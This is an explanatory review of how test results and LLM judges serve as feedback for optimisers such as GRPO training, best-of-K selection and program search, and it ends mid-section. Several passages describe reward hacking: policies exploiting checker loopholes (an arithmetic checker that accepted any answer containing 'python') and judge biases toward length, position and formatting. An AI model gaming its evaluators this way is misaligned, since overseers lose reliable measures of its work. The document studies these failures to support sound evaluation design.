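# Test Results and LLM Judges as Feedback for Optimisers: How Much Each Tells, What Shortcuts Each Teaches, and What Several Judges Can Correct

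## How an optimiser learns from its evaluator

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, improve after their initial training largely by trial and feedback, as do the prompts that instruct them and the programs they write. An optimiser is any process that changes a model, a prompt or a program to raise a score, and an evaluator is whatever supplies the score. The optimiser has no direct access to the quality of the work, only to what the evaluator returns.

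Evaluators come in two main kinds. One kind runs the work and returns execution feedback. For example, a compiler translates a program, unit tests call it with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and a timer measures its speed. The other kind asks a language model for a verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four forms of verdict: a score, a yes or no, a preference between two answers, and a pick from several options. An LLM judge can grade work that no test covers, such as an essay or a piece of medical advice, and it costs far less than a human grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

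Tests miss cases, and LLM judges reward features that have nothing to do with quality. The harm from either mistake depends on what the optimiser does with it.

### The loop and its three forms

Every optimiser repeats one cycle: propose a candidate, evaluate it, then keep it or change it. The forms differ in what changes.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which researchers call the policy while it is in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round into four steps. The policy writes several answers to one question; the evaluator scores each answer; the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group; and an update to the model's parameters makes the better answers more likely next time. The usual recipe for the comparison is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If answer *i* in a group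 receives reward *r_i*, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer and a negative one lowers it. Suppose that two of eight answers pass a test and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If only one answer passes, its advantage rises to +2.6, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of this as p^N + (1−p)^N for N answers with success rate p. For eight answers from a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, that is 43%.

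Search rewrites a text, such as a prompt, program or configuration file, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version. The evaluator returns a score and side information, which is everything else it can report, such as error messages, individual test results, sub-scores or written criticism. A language model reads this feedback for two or three examples at a time and proposes a new version of the text. The system keeps any version that scores highest on at least one task or metric, even if its average isn't the best, so that later versions can build on its strengths.

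The simplest form of optimisation against an evaluator is picking the best of K candidates. A model writes K answers, the evaluator scores them, and the system delivers the highest-scoring one. This counts as optimisation because the evaluator's scores determine which answer the user gets, even though the model doesn't learn and the cycle runs only once.

### One faulty function, four evaluators

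The following function, in the programming language Java, should return the median of a list of whole numbers:

```java
double median(int[] a) {
    Arrays.sort(a);
    return a[a.lenght / 2];
}
```

It has a misspelling in the third line. It also has a logic error. The median of a list of even length is the average of the two middle values, but this function returns the upper one.

The compiler stops at the misspelling and reports that it cannot find a symbol named `lenght`. The message gives the line, the misspelled word and the kind of mistake, which is nearly enough to fix the error, and a compiler almost never reports this kind of error falsely. But a clean compilation shows only that the code is well formed, so once the spelling is corrected, the program compiles with the logic error still in it.

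A unit test calls the corrected function with 1, 2, 3, 4, expects 2.5 and receives 3.0. The optimiser now has an input on which the function fails and the size of the error, but it must still work out the cause. Tests can also accept a wrong function or reject a correct one. If the suite checks only that 1, 2, 3 gives 2 and that 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 2.5, a function that returns the average passes, although it should return the median. A test may reject a correct function because whoever wrote the test used another convention, in which the median of a list of even length is the lower middle value. Test suites with too few cases are a common problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, cites an experiment that enlarged the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, eightyfold. Measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29%.

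A judge might give the function 7 out of 10. That score ranks the function among other candidates but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. The next candidate could score 8 by averaging the two middle values, or perhaps by adding a confident comment above unchanged code. The judge may also give both the faulty and the repaired version a 7.

A judge that writes a comment might point out that the function returns the upper middle value for lists of even length, recommend averaging the two middle values, and add that the function reorders the caller's list as a side effect. No other evaluator in this example finds the reordering, because neither test checks for it. But a judge could just as fluently write, wrongly, that the function mishandles negative numbers. The wording would not show which comment is true, and an optimiser that acts on the false one will rewrite correct code.

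### How much a signal reveals, and how often it is right

These four signals differ in how much they reveal about what to change and in how reliably they track correctness. Discussions of feedback often confuse the two. The judge's comment on `median` is detailed but may be wrong, whereas a bare "pass" from a thorough hidden test suite is reliable but gives almost no information about what to change.

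Agrawal and colleagues observe that a score can show that a candidate failed without indicating why. In their experiments, side information made the search converge several times faster. Song and colleagues note that a training loop with pass/fail rewards extracts a single bit from each attempt, while a sentence of text can locate the error or identify the constraint that the answer broke. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that judges often write out their reasoning before they score, but that training typically discards this reasoning and keeps only the score.

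Reliability has standard measures. All of them need a set of outputs whose correctness somebody already knows, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | Definition | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts | An evaluator that accepts everything reaches 100% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts | An evaluator that rejects everything reaches 0% |
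| Youden's J | TPR minus FPR: 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, below 0 is worse than chance | Hides what kind of errors occur |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half | Pools easy and hard questions |
| Calibration | Of the outputs that the evaluator rates 80% likely to be correct, 80% are | Always answering with the overall average is calibrated and useless |
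| Mutual information | Bits by which the verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness | An evaluator that is always wrong scores as high as one that is always right |

The mutual information between a verdict V and correctness C is I(V;C) = H(C) − H(C|V), the uncertainty about C before the verdict minus the uncertainty that remains after it. A pass/fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and it can reach that maximum only when half of the outputs are correct. When one output in ten is correct, even a perfect verdict carries 0.47 bits.

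Real evaluators fall short of this ceiling by very different amounts. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. A rule-based program that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, the rule provides about 0.75 bits per verdict and the judge about 0.20.

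Part of the information loss happens when the judge writes its verdict. Before writing "yes" or "no", the judge assigns a probability to each, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats the written verdict as a degraded, one-bit version of that probability. Answers with a 55% and a 99% probability of "yes" will usually both get a "yes", which hides the ranking between them. However, a small number of bits doesn't limit the size of the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the evaluator, or three bits for eight candidates, and adds that a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

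An optimiser compares answers to the same question, so it also needs a judge that can reliably tell those answers apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, the scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many teams would find acceptable. Yet picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect picking would have made over random choice. Most of the agreement was about which prompts drew good answers in general. Within a single prompt the correlation was 0.27, and because the judge used only about 20 distinct values, two thirds of all pairs were ties. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking the judge directly which one was better raised the share of the possible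 improvement to 61%. Landesberg did not test training, but GRPO also uses only the differences within a group of answers, because it subtracts the group's mean score. Inflating every score by the same amount therefore does no harm, but GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score.

Finer scores can therefore help even when they are no more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions with judges that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight training settings and better models in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, ratings produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than that judge's true/false verdicts in every setting. This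 suggests that more accurate judging does not always produce a better model, but the size of the effect is uncertain because several of the gains are within the spread between repeated runs and the final grader was itself a language model.

### Why optimisation magnifies errors

Suppose a judge's only flaw is that it prefers any answer ending in a confident summary, right or wrong, to every other answer, and that one answer in twenty ends that way. Someone who uses the judge to grade a finished model will hardly notice, since the flaw affects 5% of the grades. But if the same judge picks the best of 16 candidates, there is a 56% chance that at least one ends in a confident summary, and then such an answer wins. In GRPO the effect builds up over time. On a hard question where every other answer fails, the one answer with the summary gets the full advantage of +2.6, and the policy writes more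 such answers in the next round. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including false positives.

Random errors are much less dangerous. With them, correct answers earn an average reward equal to the evaluator's true positive rate (TPR), and wrong answers earn one equal to its false positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two rates is J. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is above zero, wrong answers disappear over training and noise only slows learning. When J is zero the policy drifts, and when it is below zero wrong answers become dominant. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the test results, and it switched from improving to getting worse at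 the predicted boundary, J = 0.

Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected partly support this. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% inverted, which the theory does not predict. The direction of the errors also matters. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), wrongly rejecting 10% of answers lowered a GRPO-trained model's score on six benchmarks by 0.6 points, while wrongly accepting 10% lowered it by 1.6.

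However, if the evaluator's errors depend on some property of the answer, the policy can learn to produce that property. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Training ended with 0.6% of answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that neither the overall error rate nor J is a good predictor of how patterned errors will affect training.

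LLM judges make many systematic errors of this kind, and researchers have known the main ones since 2023. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, and even GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. Most judges favoured whichever answer came first. When 23 answers were padded with a reworded copy of their own lists, two of the three judges preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to favour their own outputs, by 10 and 25 percentage points of win rate, but there was too little data to tell whether this was bias. Later work on same-family preference examines the question with better controls. Judges also passed wrong solutions to mathematics problems that they could solve themselves. GPT-4 did so in 14 of 20 trials without an answer key (as a reference-free judge) and in 3 of 20 with one (as a reference-based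 judge). These weaknesses have since become smaller but still exist. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which takes pairs of answers with a known winner, adds one irrelevant feature in the loser's favour, and counts how many previously correct verdicts flip. Over twelve such features, the rate was 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most persistent biases were towards length, position and attractive formatting. Extra length flipped 31% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, and formatting flipped 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The judges in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be too high for the newest models.

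Any such feature is a shortcut if it raises the evaluator's score without improving the work, and raising the score through shortcuts is called reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, high scores and good work tend to go together. Later, the policy produces kinds of output that the evaluator's makers did not anticipate, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those outputs. Tests allow shortcuts too, as when the average-for-median function above passes a thin test suite.

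An optimiser's score can rise while it produces fewer correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides accepted answers into correct ones and "hacks". If the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 70% during training while the share of hacks among accepted answers grows from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 35%. The paper proves that no analysis of the training record alone, however complete, can reliably detect this, because the same record would arise if every accepted answer were correct, so detection requires information about correctness from outside the training loop.

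Researchers therefore keep a gold check, a trusted measure of correctness that the optimiser never sees, and track whether it rises with the score. For `median`, the gold check could compare the code's output on a thousand random lists with that of a library function known to be right.

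## Error messages, test results and written critiques compared

In the `median` example, a compiler, a unit test and a critic each found a different fault. To measure how much each kind of feedback helps, researchers keep the model and task fixed and change only the feedback. In code repair experiments, the model gets a faulty program and a message about it, and has one or a few attempts to fix it. In search experiments, an optimiser tries many candidates, with side information in one run and only the score in another.

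### One faulty program, six kinds of feedback

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 572 Python repair tasks from three sources. HumanEval supplied short, self-contained functions, and CoderEval supplied functions from real projects, which depend on code elsewhere in the project. The remaining 178 tasks are real bugs that can each be fixed within one function. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of issues reported by users on GitHub. For the HumanEval and CoderEval tasks, Dai and colleagues obtained faulty programs by swapping operators or constants in correct solutions, asking a language model to insert subtle mistakes, and collecting wrong answers that a model had written without being asked for errors.

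GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, then tried to repair one faulty program per task. Each model received the faulty code, a description of what the code should do, and one of six kinds of feedback. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed their tests after a single repair, averaged over the five models.

| Feedback | What the model receives | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
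|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Test results, compiler messages, the minimal message and the informed critic's comments | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| Informed critic | Comments from an LLM that has the correct solution | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Test results | Failing inputs, error traces and expected outputs | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| Minimal | A fixed message that the code is wrong | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
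| Compiler | Warnings from tools that inspect the code | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Uninformed critic | Comments from an LLM without the correct solution | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |

The minimal message is a useful baseline because it indicates only that the program is wrong. Compared with it, test results raised the share of programs repaired by 4.8 percentage points and the informed critic raised it by 9.8. Compiler messages and the uninformed critic gave more detail than the baseline, but each lowered the share by about 4 points.

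The label "compiler" is somewhat misleading. These messages came from static analysers such as pylint, which examine Python code without running it and warn about untidy style and unused variables as well as errors. If the fault is a plus sign where a minus sign should be, such a tool won't detect it, and any warnings it gives will point the model to something else. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) confirmed that repair rates in Python vary with the kind of feedback and extended the comparison to Java, which has a real compiler. It separates faults that prevent a program from compiling from logical faults, which only a test run can reveal. An average such as 49.2% therefore depends on how many faults of each kind a benchmark contains, and is a poor measure of how useful a compiler message is when the program doesn't compile.

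In one task, different kinds of feedback led to different repairs. The program failed because of an extra argument in `_create_signature_hash`, a function for checking digital signatures. The test results included an error trace that identified the mismatch, and the model fixed the program by removing the argument. The static analyser reported unused arguments, and the model made a partial correction that left the original error in place. The minimal message led to a superficial edit that also failed. The uninformed critic wrote detailed, well-organised advice about importing encryption keys and hash function compatibility. The model responded with a more complicated program that handled more error conditions but still passed the wrong number of arguments. The informed critic identified the exact mismatch and a mistake in how the program imported the key, and the model fixed both.

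### What the critic knows

Dai and colleagues used LLMs such as GPT-4o-mini to write both critics' comments. The main difference is that the informed critic had the correct program as well as the faulty one. This added 14 points on average and turned the least effective feedback into nearly the most effective. The informed critic is an extreme case of a reference-based judge. It can describe how the two programs differ without working out why the faulty one fails, so a model that follows its description is partly copying the solution.

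Few optimisers have access to a critic like this, because anyone who already has the correct program doesn't need to search for it. The main exception is training on tasks with known solutions. For other uses, it is fairer to compare test results, at 57.9%, with the uninformed critic, at 48.8%. Even this comparison probably underestimates critics, because GPT-4o-mini is weaker than several of the models it advised.

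The test results also had an advantage because Dai and colleagues used the same tests to produce the feedback and to grade the repair, so the feedback gave the model some of the exact outputs that the grader would check. They had no hidden gold check to show how many repairs fitted those cases without fixing the function in general.

The informed critic's advantage over test results was also smaller for models that were better at repair. It was 6.9 points for Qwen2.5, 6.6 for GLM-4 and 6.4 for GPT-4o, but only 2.9 for Claude 3.5 and 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1, the two best repairers. On HumanEval and CoderEval, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with test results than with the critic. A strong model may need the critic's explanation less because it can find the cause of a failure from the failing case. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if it holds, such explanations would help current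 models less than the averages suggest.

An earlier paper, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), found that the quality of the critique limits repair. It studied a loop in which a model writes a program, runs it against tests, explains the failure and writes a new version. Since each repair takes extra calls to the model, it compared this loop with drawing the same total number of fresh programs. On 300 problems from the APPS benchmark, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was slightly lower than with 22 fresh ones.

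Better explanations produced much larger gains. Olausson and colleagues had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explain the failures of Code Llama, a weaker model, and had GPT-4 explain those of GPT-3.5. In every case, repair then beat both fresh sampling and repair using the model's own explanations, at all budgets. In a small experiment, replacing GPT-4's explanations with those of human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. The explainer always had the error message or failing test, so these figures show how much a good explanation adds to execution feedback. Dai and colleagues combined test results only with comments from the informed critic, which had the solution. They did not test adding a critic without the solution, which is all that most real systems could do.

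### Repeated attempts and richer traces

Dai and colleagues also let the models continue for three rounds, with new feedback of the same kind after each repair. Most of the improvement came in the second round. On CoderEval, the average over the five models rose from 41.4% to 49.1% with test results and from 41.0% to 51.2% with the informed critic. With the uninformed critic it rose only from 31.5% to 34.5%, so repetition widened the gap between this critic and the other two kinds of feedback.

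Execution can also return a runtime trace, a record of which lines ran and what values the variables took on the way to a failure. *DynaFix* (2025) tested such traces on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and reports that a model given only the faulty code repaired 13.0% of 483 bugs confined to one function. With traces and repeated attempts, it repaired 38.5%. It repaired far fewer with exception messages alone, or with traces but a single attempt. The method repaired only 7.2% of bugs that spanned several functions, though this was still more than three times the rate with code alone.

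*CausalRepair* (2026) tested a repair system that uses repeated attempts and traces from the faulty program, and removed each feature in turn. Without the traces, the number of correct fixes fell by 26.5%. Without repeated attempts, it fell by 18.5%, from 313 to 255. The traces show how an error spreads through the program, while the next test run shows whether the attempted fix worked.

However, even accurate, detailed measurements don't always show what to change. Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) point out in *EffiPair* that a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, locates the slow part but offers little guidance on how to rewrite it. Their system instead finds two similar programs that differ in speed and tells the model how their code and behaviour differ, which suggests what to change. It achieved the best efficiency score in all nine combinations of three models and three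 benchmarks.

### Removing the explanation and keeping the score

Code repair involves a few attempts at a single program. Agrawal and colleagues used search experiments to test whether detailed feedback still matters when an optimiser can try many candidates. They ran *optimize_anything* on three kinds of task, first with side information and then with the score alone.

In circle packing, the optimiser writes a program that places 26 circles in a square without overlap and makes the sum of their radii as large as possible. The side information consists of the circles' positions and radii, the size of any overlaps and a picture of the arrangement. In the kernel task, the optimiser writes small programs that run standard operations on a graphics processor, and the score depends on their speed relative to the versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The side information includes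 compiler errors with line numbers, actual and expected outputs, and passages from the documentation. Each kernel can have its own search (single-task mode), or searches for several kernels can share their discoveries (multi-task mode). The third task is to improve a prompt for the Facility Support Analysis dataset.

| Task | Measure | With side information | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Score as a share of the best result | 100% | 93.96% |
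| Kernels, single-task | At least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Kernels, single-task | Mean speed relative to PyTorch | 4.11× | 1.15× |
| Kernels, multi-task | At least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch | 40% | 0% |
| Kernels, multi-task | Mean speed relative to PyTorch | 1.15× | 1.03× |
| Prompt | Runs needed to reach a validation score of 0.80 | about 100 | about 600 |
| Prompt | Final test score | 86.32 | 82.5 |

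Side information helped in every task, although the kernel results rest on small numbers. The single-task percentages correspond to 10 and 4 kernels out of 31. A few very fast kernels must also account for much of the mean of 4.11, since two thirds of the kernels were less than 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch. The large effect on kernels still makes sense, because a low score doesn't distinguish a kernel that fails to compile from one that computes the wrong result. Some of the gain may come from the documentation, which is useful but doesn't result from running anything.

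The prompt experiment was narrower because its only side information was a score for each aspect of the output, reported alongside the total. The sixfold saving therefore demonstrates the value of detailed feedback, not of execution itself. An LLM judge could provide the same kind of detail by grading each aspect separately, but its usefulness would depend on whether those grades were accurate.

*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) tested execution feedback in prompt optimisation more directly. Its system improves the prompt GPT-5 uses to write database queries or Python programs. An optimiser model reads examples of successful and failed programs and what happened when they ran, then proposes revisions to the prompt. The system accepts a revision only if it does better on separate validation tasks. When Lu and colleagues removed the examples but kept the validation scores, the share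 of correct queries on the BIRD-SQL benchmark fell from 63.55% to 59.15%. The original prompt had achieved 59.39%, so searching by score alone gained nothing on this benchmark. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the share of correct programs fell from 52.5% to 50.08%, still above the original prompt's 47.93%.

The successful examples also mattered, because failures show the optimiser what to change but not what to preserve. When it was given both kinds of example, the accepted changes fixed an average of 2.23 wrong programs for every correct one they broke, compared with 1.91 when it was given only failures.

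### Comments from a judge

When no test exists, a judge has to provide the side information. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the optimiser writes code that draws pictures, and a vision-language model (an LLM that can process images) rates one aspect of each picture at a time. Five human evaluators unanimously preferred the final pictures to the first attempts. This is evidence that the judge works as an evaluator, but it doesn't show whether its written comments add anything to its scores.

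Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, separated the two using WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The optimiser improves the agent's program, which determines how the underlying language model searches, reads pages and chooses a product. WebShop can calculate how well a purchase fits the request, but Teng and colleagues withheld this reward from the optimiser and used it as the gold check.

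They first developed the judge on clothing purchases with known rewards. Over 20 rounds, a model revised the judge's code and instructions to bring its scores closer to those rewards. They then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to the agent's program for buying garden, beauty, electronics and grocery products. In each round, GPT-5.5 read the feedback and proposed new programs, and the system kept the one with the highest average score from the judge.

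Programs from searches that used the judge's scores and comments earned an average reward of 0.687 on 500 unseen shopping tasks, compared with 0.661 for programs from searches that used scores alone. The standard deviations over five searches per condition were 0.061 and 0.018, respectively. The difference of 0.026 is slightly smaller than its standard error of about 0.029, and Teng and colleagues call the gain uncertain. The experiment is weak evidence that a judge's comments help.

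The quality of the judge made a far clearer difference. The same kind of search reached only 0.333 with the original judge, and 0.580 with a judge whose instructions Teng and colleagues had optimised without changing its code. The developed judge also relied less on an LLM's opinion than its name suggests. Without any calls to a language model, its code produced scores on unseen clothing tasks that were as accurate as the complete judge's.

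In one example, an agent was asked to buy an ivory and blue rug of a certain size for less than $130. It bought a matching rug for $100, but in the wrong size. The true reward was 0.83. A judge with a fixed list of criteria gave the purchase 0.32 and criticised the size but also, wrongly, the price. The developed judge gave it 0.83 and criticised only the size. An optimiser that relied on the first judge would undervalue a fairly good program and try to correct its handling of prices, which already worked.

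A second task in the same study comes close to directly comparing measurement with LLM judging under the same search procedure and budget. In PushT, a program has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Because the positions are visible, the developed judge learned to calculate exactly how much of the target the block covered, while the fixed judge used an LLM to estimate success. Starting from an unimproved program, 40 rounds of search reached an average coverage of 0.768 with the exact calculation and 0.620 with the LLM's estimate. Choosing the best program from the LLM-judged search would have raised its result only to about 0.65, so the inaccurate feedback did most of its damage earlier, by leading the search to worse candidates. Since the judges supplied both scores and guidance for revisions, the experiment does not show how much of the damage came from each.

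### Whether the optimiser needs to know the score

All these systems let the model reason about its past results. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*, question whether that is necessary. They argue that a language model can already suggest many plausible improvements to a program, and that existing optimisers waste good ideas by accepting or rejecting them in bundles. Suppose a rewrite contains three edits that would individually change a game program's win rate by +4, +3 and −10 percentage points. Together they lower it by 3 points, so the optimiser rejects the whole rewrite, including the two improvements.

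Their method separates proposing from choosing:

1. The model receives the task description and the current program, but no scores, and proposes several edits to separate parts of the code.
2. The system discards every edit that causes an execution error.
3. It evaluates combinations of the remaining edits, either all of them or a sample, and keeps the combination with the highest score.

In the example above, it would keep the first two edits and gain 7 points. The score still determines which program is kept, but the model never receives it as input.

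Fu and colleagues compared edit recombination with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two search systems that show the model earlier programs with their scores. The tasks were to write programs that play the board games Othello and Battleship, each at two levels of difficulty. Edit recombination achieved an average score of 0.61, against 0.36 for OpenEvolve and 0.33 for ShinkaEvolve. Most of the difference came from Othello against a strong opponent, where edit recombination won 85% of games and the others won at most 15%. When two other language models replaced the original one, edit recombination still averaged about 0.60, and the best rival reached 0.46.

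In further tests of why it worked, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.46 without recombination, and to 0.55 with example programs added to the prompt. In a separate experiment, removing the scored examples from OpenEvolve made little difference to its performance, which suggests the model had not been learning much from them.

Fu and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning credit. The result of a game depends on many interacting decisions, so a single win rate doesn't show which part of the program to change. They also prove that a finite list of scores cannot determine which of two untested programs is better. But the proof assumes that the relation between a program's underlying quality and its score can take any form. Under that assumption, nobody could learn from any finite set of examples. Fu and colleagues note that the result no longer holds if programs of similar quality must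 have similar scores.

The comparison also has two limits. First, it gave each method the same number of steps, but one step of edit recombination can involve many evaluations, since five edits alone allow 31 combinations. Second, the method withholds scores, whereas the side information in the other experiments consisted of error messages, failing cases and sub-scores. The results are therefore compatible with those of Agrawal and colleagues. Scores alone give a model little to reason about, so removing them does little harm, and adding an explanation to them helps a good deal. Testing whether explanations are also dispensable would require adding compiler errors and failed tests to the prompt that generates the edits. Fu and colleagues say that performance feedback remains essential for tasks the model knows little about.

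If credit assignment is the obstacle, the system can also do part of it for the model. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) describes a method that records which functions and constants each edit changed and how every measurement changed afterwards, then puts this record in the next prompt. The method was tested on programs that search a collection of documents and rank the results. On three datasets, with the same search method and 100 rounds each, ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.358 when the model read mainly the overall score. It rose to 0.382 when the model also read the separate measurements, and to 0.403 with the record of edits. Adding the record helped on two of the three datasets, and results varied considerably between runs. On circle packing, which has only one score, the full method did no better than the standard search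 (2.617 against 2.619).

A model's existing knowledge also limits what it can do with feedback. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had models improve kernels in two programming languages over up to five rounds. After each round, one LLM either diagnosed the error or suggested further improvements, and another rewrote the code. In CUDA, a common language for graphics processors, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose from round to round. In TVM IR, a much rarer language, that share fell, even though each task began with a correct program. Redko and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on what the model learned in training than on the feedback it accumulates. This complicates the claim that feedback is essential on unfamiliar tasks, where models may need it most but are also least able to use it.

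Withholding feedback from the model protects it from misleading comments but not from misleading scores. Edit recombination picks the highest-scoring of many combinations, so, like any best-of-K selection, it favours those that the evaluator overrates. Fu and colleagues observed a mild form of this in Othello. When they estimated each win rate from only a few games, the selected programs won nearly all the games used for selection but did noticeably worse in new ones. Playing more games per estimate soon closed most of the gap, but repeating the evaluation would not remove an LLM judge's consistent preference for some irrelevant feature.

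## Training a software agent on tests, on a learned score, and on both

The repair and search systems above don't change the model's parameters, so a wrong verdict affects only the program or prompt being worked on. Reinforcement learning uses verdicts to update the parameters, so a wrong one can also affect the model's later work. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with a learned score in reinforcement learning by training the same software agent with four different rewards. A software agent is a language model that works inside a code repository. It receives a bug report, searches and edits files, runs commands and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

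### What a pass or a fail leaves out

The usual reward is 1 if the patch passes the task's unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. Shum and colleagues object that this is sparse, because an attempt may take a hundred steps and the agent gets only one bit of feedback at the end. A clean fix earns the same 1 as a clumsy one, and, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also points out, an attempt that fails through a minor slip at the end earns the same 0 as an aimless one. Groups of attempts with identical results give GRPO no training signal, which is more wasteful here because a software agent's attempts take a lot of compute to produce.

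Faulty tests are a particular risk here because automated pipelines assemble most of the training tasks, often without checking the quality of the tests. Tests from GitHub projects are often too specific, and some are unrelated to the reported bug.

Sparse feedback and faulty tests are separate problems. A finer score can make the feedback less sparse, but it compensates for faulty tests only if it correctly judges solutions that the tests misjudge.

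### A scorer that learned from test results

The scorer in *SWE-RM* is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reads the full record of an attempt, including the patch, and answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. The reward uses the probabilities behind that answer. If *l_Y* and *l_N* are the log-probabilities of the two words, the score is

s = exp(l_Y) / (exp(l_Y) + exp(l_N))

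If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, s is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The learned score comes from a trained reward model rather than an off-the-shelf judge. Shum and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 make more than 400,000 attempts at programming tasks, kept about 100,000 usable ones, and labelled each by running the task's tests. They then trained the reward model to predict these labels, so its standard of correctness comes from tests.

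*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) shows how much training on test labels improves a judge. Without training as a judge, a version of the same Qwen3 model identified 51 of the 14,704 failures (0.3%) among 43,445 attempts by a coding agent. After training on test labels, it identified 64% of the failures and still accepted 85% of the successful attempts.

A scorer trained on faulty tests may repeat their faults. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, because these often have unfair tests, and they believe a large and varied data set lets the scorer judge correctly despite the remaining errors. That is plausible for errors that differ from task to task, but a gap common to many test suites, such as a lack of unusual inputs, would probably still affect the scorer.

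The scorer also needed many training examples and the capacity to read long attempts. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its scores and the actual success rate of attempts with similar scores, fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000. A version limited to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) could read only 12.5% of the attempts in full. Raising the limit to 256,000 let it read all of them, and the share of issues solved by the attempt it picked out of 32 rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

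### The combined reward

Shum and colleagues add the score to a fixed amount that depends on how the attempt ended:

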